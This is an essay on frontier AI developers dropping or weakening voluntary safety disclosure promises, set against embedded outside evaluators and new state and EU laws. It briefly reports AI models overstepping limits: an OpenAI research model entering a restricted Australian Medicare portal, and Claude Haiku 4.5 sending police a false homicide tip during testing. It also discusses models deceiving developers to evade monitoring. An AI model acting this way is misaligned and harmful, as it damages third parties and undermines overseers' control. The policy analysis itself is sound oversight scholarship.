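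Dropping a promise to publish regular reports also makes silence harder to interpret. In 1985, the economist Ronald Dye showed that companies can withhold bad news more easily when outsiders aren't sure the companies have any news. If a developer has promised a report every six months and none appears, outsiders know it is missing. Without the promise, they can't tell whether the developer found nothing, ran no tests or disliked the results.

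### What competitors could learn

Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports to protect technical details of its models and training methods, trade secrets and other confidential business information. Outside reviewers who see the full reports must not reveal a model's architecture, its size or what it cost. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it similarly withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

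Outsiders can judge many safety questions without such details. They can understand that a model can help a novice make a weapon, or that users can get around its filters, without knowing how many parameters it has. The risks of research automation are harder to discuss without helping competitors. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. According to Mowshowitz, using AI to improve AI is also the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this effort fails. An honest assessment of the risk would show competitors how far ahead or behind they are.

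The timing of a disclosure can also reveal information. When Anthropic keeps its 30-day promise to publicly discuss a riskier internal model, competitors will learn that the model exists, even if the discussion contains little detail. A report published on a regular schedule reveals less.

Anthropic made both of these promises in the same revision that dropped its notice to the government. If competitive disadvantage had been decisive, it should have kept the notice and not made the promises. Competitors would learn nothing from a letter to one agency unless it leaked, and US law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information when they answer freedom-of-information requests.

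### Information that attackers could use

In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished several kinds. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, can be dangerous, and so can a general idea without the details. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also help an attacker who would otherwise have overlooked it.

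Tests for biological weapons risk can create all of these hazards. To learn whether a model could help a terrorist, evaluators may ask it to plan the steps of making a pathogen, correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure or work around a lack of expertise. A full record would show which steps the model got right and which questions its filters failed to block. A developer can remove most of the hazard by publishing only its conclusion that the model gives significant help, but attackers would still learn which model to try.

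Even this remaining hazard was small for Anthropic's old notice, because the company publicly announced its ASL-3 protections when it activated them. A private message to an agency would have given attackers no further information.

### The cryptography findings

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to handle a severe information hazard publicly. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. On 5 December, they told the public in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, without naming the algorithms or revealing their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies also moved their own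 switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

A full account could have helped attackers read private communications. The companies told the government first, which gave officials time to prepare, and then announced that the problem existed, which gave everyone else a reason to replace vulnerable systems sooner. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so the public did not have to rely entirely on the companies' word.

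The case shows that developers can warn a government about something extremely sensitive without publishing it, but not that they would do so reliably without a promise. This discovery was too important to keep from the government for long, and announcing it advertised how capable the companies' models were. A finding that one company's model is unusually good at helping novices make weapons would be much less flattering.

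A developer might also hesitate to tell a government agency about a dangerous ability if the agency could respond by asking it to stop work. The New York Times reported, according to a December 2026 summary by Digg, that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement.

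Anthropic had a particular reason to worry about this. In February 2026, Nolan recounts, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic had refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a national security risk, and the two sides are still in court over it. Anthropic dropped its promise of notice in the same month, but the rewrite was already well under way, and the company still told the government about the cryptography findings despite the dispute.

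### Publication, private notice and consultation

The costs differ considerably between the kinds of promise.

| Promise | Legal cost | Competitive cost | Security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | High: anyone can quote the findings in a lawsuit | High for research automation, methods and timing | High unless the developer leaves out dangerous details |
| Private notice to a government | Lower, but officials may act on it and courts may order its release | Low unless it leaks | Low if the recipient keeps it secure |
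| Consultation with outside experts | An independent expert's criticism may be strong evidence | Reviewers may learn methods, but contracts can bind them to secrecy | More people hold sensitive material |

Consulting a reviewer exposes a developer to different risks than publishing does. A reviewer may see far more than the public does, but the developer chooses the reviewer and can require secrecy. The larger risk is that the reviewer disagrees with the developer. An expert's written opinion that a company underestimated a danger would do more damage in court than the company's own cautious language, and it might well persuade customers and regulators too.

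These differences make cost a reasonable explanation for weaker publication promises and for OpenAI's retreat from independent audits, but a poor one for dropping a private notice. Under the decision rule for cutting promises, even a low cost could be enough if nobody would object, but then the main reason for the cut would be that the promise had no defender.

### Redaction, private channels and delay

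A developer that finds a promise too burdensome can often change how it keeps the promise instead of dropping it, most simply by redacting what it publishes. This works well for trade secrets and dangerous technical details, because a reader can usually understand a conclusion without them. Redaction is a poor protection against legal risk, because if a company publishes a finding that its model is dangerous, a lawyer can use that finding in court even if the company has blacked out every detail of the test.

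A company can also abuse redaction by hiding an embarrassing result and calling it sensitive. Anthropic has adopted two checks on this. First, it promises to disclose each redaction, which restores part of the pressure that Grossman and Milgrom described, because readers know that something is missing and can suspect the worst. Second, when it commissions an external review, it asks the reviewer to assess whether its redactions fairly balance its legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. The reviewer also reports whether any redacted material is relevant to their disagreements with the company.

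Anthropic's treatment of these reviewers suggests that it trusts private channels a great deal. It will withhold material from them only to comply with the law or to preserve its legal rights, for instance if it would lose the right to treat information as confidential by sharing it. It rules out withholding information "merely because it is sensitive or to reduce the risk of a leak". An outside reviewer may therefore see more than most of Anthropic's own staff do. A company willing to share this much with outsiders under contract could hardly argue that a short private message to a government agency was too dangerous to send. With private channels, however, the public has to trust the recipient to understand the information and act on it.

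Delaying disclosure helps when the harm it would cause fades with time. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell its maker privately and publish later, often after 90 days, so the maker has time to fix it. Trade secrets also lose value as competitors catch up. But a method for making a biological weapon may be just as dangerous after 90 days, and a late warning about a model can't influence the decision to release it. Anthropic already allows itself a little delay, since its Risk Reports need only describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. It introduced this gap to make thorough reports easier to prepare, not to protect secrets.

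Anthropic's notice to the government already had most of these protections, since the company could send it privately and choose its contents and timing.

OpenAI could likewise have kept its promise of independent audits and kept the findings private. Fear of helping attackers is a poor explanation for why it remained firmly committed only to the security audits, because a report on a company's security weaknesses is more useful to an attacker than a report on whether its tests were accurate.

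Anthropic's promise to publish breaches is harder to preserve, because admitting a breach creates legal risk even if the details are redacted. Reporting breaches privately to a regulator might invite an investigation. But the company could have made a narrower, still firm promise to publish a brief notice of the breaches it must already report promptly to its board.

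## Whether practice changed after the promises did

A developer can leave a promise in place and follow it, leave it in place but ignore it, drop it but continue the practice, or drop both the promise and the practice. If removing promises to outsiders has little visible effect, developers that dropped one should mostly have continued the practice. But if developers often ignored the promises they left in place, dropping one would also change little, for the less reassuring reason that they may not have been following it anyway.

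### Late and missing safety reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, until mid-April. Google said it considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card about six weeks later. During those weeks, one of its safety advisers said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

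In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models more powerful than those of the time. In 2025, their replies amounted to saying that the release in question did not need a report, or did not need one yet. Neither claimed that the promise had lapsed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

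OpenAI's next promise also covered only "frontier" models. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". It cited deep research as an example of having done so, though it had published that tool's system card about three weeks after launch. OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models, so it can release a model without a report and still say it kept its promise.

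xAI was also late with its safety framework. Gallagher reports that the February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and that the company published a fuller version in August, six months past its own deadline for meeting its Seoul pledge.

None of these lapses came after a company dropped a promise to publish. Outsiders in 2025 therefore had only weak assurance of a timely report, even from a company whose promises had not changed.

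### Safety reports in 2026

Anthropic's record in 2026 is better. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for any later frontier model that was clearly more capable. According to its policy log, it published the external version of the first such report, which covered Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026.

The company has also roughly kept to its schedule of a Risk Report every three to six months. It issued one in February 2026 and another in August, so it met the six-month limit or missed it by a few weeks at most. In April, it reported reaching two of the goals in its new safety roadmap, in keeping with its promise to grade its progress in public. Whether it reports its first missed goal will be a better test of that promise, since success is easy to report.

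A report published on time can still give readers the wrong impression. In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from using AI in its research as significant but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because a doubling of the pace of AI progress was part of Anthropic's original trigger for compulsory outside review.

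On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google has promised new evaluations whenever an update brings "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether it had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had carried out further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. If Google's account is right, it kept its promise to test, but outsiders could not see the results.

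OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex in February and a system card for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Two examples are far from a full count of the year's releases. But disputes in 2026 have mostly been about what the reports cover and how frank developers are in them, whereas in 2025 critics often complained that a report had not been published.

### Outside tests of OpenAI's models

OpenAI weakened its promises of independent audits and outside access in April 2025, but outsiders continued to test its models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers it had worked with. It gave assessors early checkpoints of o3 (versions saved during development) and the final release candidates. OpenAI released o3 the day after it revised its promises, so most of this testing must have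 taken place under the old ones and is weak evidence about the effect of dropping them.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is better evidence. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of the model's ability to work autonomously, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on its page *Scheming research*, fifteen months after the revision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also took part in a pilot that METR began in February 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how each company provided its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they produce before answering. OpenAI therefore gave researchers at least as much access after weakening its promise as before.

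The audits are harder to judge. They were meant partly to check that OpenAI reported its own results accurately. Apollo's tests add new evidence about a model, but they don't show whether OpenAI described its own tests correctly. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever commissioned an audit that checked this, so dropping the promise may have changed nothing.

While OpenAI promised access, it did not promise enough time to use it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported METR's concern that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for o1. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. The version outsiders test also matters. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argued that testers who see only a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose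 much earlier in development.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic also gave METR more than it had firmly promised. Its policy required outside review only for far more capable models, but METR reviewed an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and, in May 2026, the section of the February Risk Report on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR saw, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the review discussed.

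In September, Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, who would check whether the company was following its safety commitments. About a month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive material, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that the company cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions.

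METR's team published its first results, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that using AI in research caused most of the acceleration. However, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

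Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about these redactions. In a letter of 4 December, the company's head of UK and Ireland declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Members of Parliament therefore have an independent judgement that they would not otherwise have had, but they must take most of the reasoning on trust.

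Before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and that it depended on access the company could revoke. METR's willingness to publish an uncomfortable finding is some evidence against the worry about closeness, but not against the worry that Anthropic could revoke access. Amodei made his pledge after Anthropic last revised its safety framework, so the framework does not include the most intrusive outside scrutiny the company has accepted.

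### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September, after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field and Anthropic had announced its own plan. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
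|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; "ongoing" under Amodei's pledge | Six people for four months | Six-week pilot |
| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI joins the loop before substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected evaluations |
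| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | None on the highest-level conclusions about risk so far | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing about internal-only models |
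| Can the assessor reveal how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's work resembles contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

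Transluce, one of the assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

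With this programme, OpenAI has so far delivered only part of what Altman promised in September, but it has gone well beyond the obligations in its framework, which has not promised researchers access since April 2025. The timing suggests that a public scandal and a competitor's announcement influenced OpenAI more than anything in the framework.

### Public bodies that learned late

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, twelve weeks later, on 10 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) also reports that the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public about two weeks after the notice, according to SBS News' *OpenAI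 agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

Anthropic took almost as long to tell the Philadelphia police about a false homicide tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on 18 July the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and that the model submitted the tip through a police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). For most of that time, Anthropic seems not to have known about the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that the company discovered it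 more than two months after the model sent it. If so, Anthropic told the police within three weeks of finding out.

No promise in either company's framework, including the one Anthropic dropped in February, clearly covered these incidents. Anthropic's promise depended on the protections a model needed, not on what the model had done, and the recipient was to be a US government entity, which excludes a city police department. OpenAI does not promise in its framework to warn a foreign agency whose systems a model has entered.

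The delays therefore show how developers behaved without a promise, but not whether removing one changed their behavior. They also show that a good notification promise would need to specify more than whom to notify and by when. A promise to notify "immediately" would have done little for the Philadelphia police while Anthropic was unaware of the tip, so the company would also have had to promise to monitor what its models did during tests.

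### Sorting the cases

OpenAI's testing for persuasion is a clear case of a developer dropping both a promise and the practice. Until April 2025, its framework covered the risk that a model could manipulate people, for example to swing an election. Goldman and Kahn reported that when OpenAI removed that category, it said it would stop assessing the risk before release. It instead addressed the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse, which can catch some abuse after release but don't measure how persuasive a model is beforehand. Outsiders would no longer find the results of persuasion tests in future safety reports.

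| Case | Examples |
|---|---|
| Promise in place and followed | Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6; its Risk Reports of February and August 2026 |
| Promise in place but not followed, or disputed | xAI's late framework; OpenAI's missing report on GPT-4.1; Altman's pledge of employee-like access, so far met only in part |
| Promise dropped or weakened, practice continued | OpenAI's access for outside researchers |
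| Promise dropped, practice stopped | OpenAI's persuasion tests before release |
| Unknown | Anthropic's notice to the US government; OpenAI's independent audits of its risk evaluations |

The cases weakly support the proposition that removing an outward-facing commitment has little visible effect. Outside testing continued after OpenAI stopped promising it, while the practice that visibly stopped was a test the company's own staff had run. This contrast is expected, but it rests on one example of each, and both come from the same revision at the same company.

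Anthropic's disclosure of its own failures doesn't fit well into any row. As of May 2026, its policy log contained only one list of compliance lapses, from October 2024, although the company's promise to release them periodically had stood until February 2026. It may have had no other lapses to report, or may have reported them elsewhere. In October 2026, after making such notices optional, it planned a public report on the Philadelphia tip, a more embarrassing matter than a late evaluation. The promise therefore seems to be a poor guide to what the company disclosed.

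### What outsiders cannot observe

The notice to the US government may be the most important entry in the table, but the public doesn't know whether Anthropic has ever sent one. It could have sent one when it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and others since, without anybody outside the government hearing of it. Because the notices are confidential, the public would see no difference if Anthropic stopped sending them, so the lack of a visible change is not evidence that practice stayed the same.

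A developer may also continue a practice out of habit after dropping the promise. In April 2025, OpenAI already had working relationships with outside testers, and its staff knew how to prepare a system card. Such routines can run for years until a budget cut or a new manager ends them. About nine months have passed since Anthropic's rewrite, which is too short to tell a lasting practice from a habit.

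The larger difficulty is that a promise matters most when a developer would rather not keep it, which may not have happened yet. Suppose one release in twenty (an invented figure) produces safety results a developer would want to hide. Without a promise, it withholds that report and publishes the other nineteen, a publication rate of 95 per cent. After six releases, there is a 74 per cent chance (0.95 to the sixth power) that no such result has come up. In that case outsiders will have seen a perfect record, the same one they would see from a developer that would publish everything.

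METR's November assessment is one of the few cases in which an evaluator had something unwelcome to report. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion but not most of the best evidence. Allowing the conclusion to be published is an encouraging sign of the company's willingness to let bad news out, though Anthropic had already raised the same concern publicly.

### What a practice lacks without a promise

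Developers may be more willing to try something ambitious if they don't have to promise it permanently. Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders into their offices within about two months of announcing the idea, and might have moved more slowly if they had needed to write the terms into their frameworks first. Starting with a pilot is reasonable for a new kind of scrutiny that has no agreed standards.

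But outsiders have fewer commitments to cite when they challenge a developer. The Midas Project could challenge Google over Deep Think and OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because it could point to a sentence in each company's framework. The Commons committee could only ask Anthropic for the missing evidence, and Anthropic could refuse without breaking a promise.

An evaluator's position is weaker too. Transluce hopes to get broader access in early 2027, after its pilot, but it and OpenAI have not finalised the details. Transluce has editorial control over its report, will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and can take complaints to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These are good protections for the current assessment, but they do not guarantee that OpenAI will invite Transluce back after a damaging one, and an evaluator that hopes to return has some reason to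 soften its criticism.

A company can end a practice it never promised without revising any document. When OpenAI weakened its promise of audits, readers could find the change by comparing two versions of its framework. If it stopped inviting outside testers, readers would have no such texts to compare and might notice only when the next system card lacked the testers' findings.

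## Whether new laws replaced the voluntary promises

A developer cannot repeal a law the way it can delete a promise from its own policy. If new AI laws now give outsiders what the deleted promises gave them, the deletions did little harm.

### The case for removing duplicates

The redundancy view is most persuasive when several duties cover the same event. Suppose a model deceives its developer's staff to evade monitoring, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. California gives the developer 15 days to report this. From January 2027, New York will give it 72 hours. The European Union has its own definitions and deadlines. If the developer has also promised to notify a federal agency under different criteria, its staff must apply another test during an emergency, and the extra notice may tell officials little they couldn't learn elsewhere.

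A developer that describes the same practice in a voluntary policy and a legal filing may also contradict itself. California prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they comply with their frameworks, so if the two descriptions differ, an investigator may suspect that one of them is wrong. Describing the practice once, in a document that lawyers have checked, is safer. Unlike a voluntary promise, a law binds competitors, so obeying it doesn't put a careful company at a disadvantage.

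Anthropic welcomed California's law partly because it would make voluntary practices permanent. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards, the company dropped its promise to notify the US government and did not mention the change in its changelog. This contradicts its statement about the law only if the law did not cover that notice.

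Legislators have also given developers ways to avoid duplication without deleting their voluntary promises. California accepts a system card as the report it requires with each new model if the card contains the required information. The state's emergency office can also designate an equivalent federal rule that developers may follow to meet California's incident-reporting duty. Overlapping duties therefore waste less effort than their number suggests.

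### The two compliance documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's law took effect. The framework describes how the company assesses the risks of its models helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of sabotage and loss of control. It also describes how the company secures model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic uses the framework to meet its legal duties and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In July 2026, it still said the voluntary policy set out best practice "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

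This division explains at least one gap in the voluntary policy. GovAI noticed that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. The compliance framework does cover them, so someone reading only the voluntary policy might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had stopped assessing them.

The company's security audits are a less reassuring case. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to developing plans for audits, which it expected to include checks on a sample of its security controls and regular tests by renowned outside experts, and it planned to share the findings with management. In the corresponding passage of the compliance framework, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This covers the same subject in much less detail. Zhu took the passage from the July 2026 edition. Because Anthropic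 has withdrawn the earlier editions, readers cannot check what it promised in the framework in February, when it removed the audits from the voluntary policy.

The compliance framework also depends on the voluntary policy. Anthropic revised one of its thresholds for automated research in June and July 2026, and according to its changelog, the July revision was meant to match a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Later changes to the voluntary policy can therefore still affect a promise that has moved into the compliance framework. But the promise may become easier to enforce, since California can fine a developer that breaks the framework it published to comply with the law.

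OpenAI (2026) released its own compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. It applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements in California and the EU, and covers model reporting, incident response, outside expert input and changes to the framework itself. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI cannot have moved its promises of audits and outside access into the new document, because it had dropped them thirteen months earlier.

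Relocation seems to be rare. Of the 230 commitments in Zhu's study that were weakened, removed or relocated, only eight were relocated, and some of those may have moved into a list of non-binding recommendations instead of a legal document. Moving promises into compliance documents therefore explains very few of the cuts. The count does not refute the view that new laws made the promises redundant, because a law can replace a promise without the developer moving any text.

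A developer can cover the EU's code of practice and its own voluntary commitments in one document. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for a hypothetical company, drawing mainly on the code and also on the common elements of existing voluntary policies.

### What California, New York and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

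These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they approach ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require them to use third parties. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

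Other information goes privately to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

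California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts if the risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape control counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California's deadlines therefore probably did not apply when an OpenAI model entered Australia's Medicare portal or when Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

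New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is very similar to California's law because the legislature amended it to match. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature passed the amendments after that. The publication duties in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* are now nearly word for word the same as California's, and so is the definition of a critical safety incident in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*.

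The main differences concern reporting. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened. It needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may also require developers to send it their frameworks and more information after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*. Large developers must also register with the office, and those that don't face a fine of $1,000 a day under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

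The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full framework, as well as a report on each high-risk model before they put it on the European market. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Code goes further than either American law on outside scrutiny because it requires independent evaluators to test the riskiest models. It exempts models no more dangerous than an existing safe one, and developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

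| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties under the AI Act from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Published | Framework; a report with each new frontier model | Same | Summaries, where necessary |
| Sent privately | Summaries of risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | Same summaries, to the Department of Financial Services | Full framework and model reports, to the AI Office |
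| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose how far outsiders took part | Same | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

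The European penalty is by far the largest. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone would be about $500 million. Only the state attorneys general can sue for the American penalties in the table. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* states that the Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

### Whether the state laws will last

Congress could override the state laws. A draft federal bill reported in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. According to the law firm analysis *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for federal legislation instead of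 a patchwork of state laws.

The states have gone ahead anyway. By October, Illinois had enacted a frontier AI law as well, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, and that the state has opened registration for large developers.

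The possibility that Congress will pre-empt state laws still weakens the argument that those laws make voluntary promises redundant. If a developer deletes a promise because California requires the same thing, and Congress then suspends California's law, outsiders have neither the promise nor the law to rely on. Keeping the promise would have added very little work while the law was in force, since the developer had to do the same things anyway.

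### Comparing the dropped promises with the laws

The table compares each of the main promises that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI dropped or weakened with the closest legal duty. It covers recipient, trigger, content and enforceability, as well as how promptly and publicly developers must give the information. "Yes" means that the legal duty gives outsiders at least as much as the promise did.

| Promise | Closest legal duty | Recipient | Trigger | Content | Timing | Publicity | Enforceability |
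|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: notice to the US government | California's internal-use summaries | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: evaluation details on unreleased models, to a US agency | California's internal-use summaries | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: periodic public information on breaches | None | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic: experts' advice during assessments | EU outside evaluations | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
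| OpenAI: audits of its risk evaluations | EU outside evaluations | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI: access for researchers and governments | EU outside evaluations and the Commission's powers to inspect models | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI: "immediate" notice to law enforcement | California's 24-hour rule | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

California's SB 53 replaces Anthropic's promise to notify the US government better than one might expect. Anthropic had not said what its notice would contain or set a deadline for it, whereas SB 53 requires a summary of a risk assessment every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Both the notice and the summaries are private, and SB 53 exempts the summaries from public-records requests. The law is also easier to enforce than the promise, since the attorney general can seek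 up to $1 million if a developer fails to send a summary.

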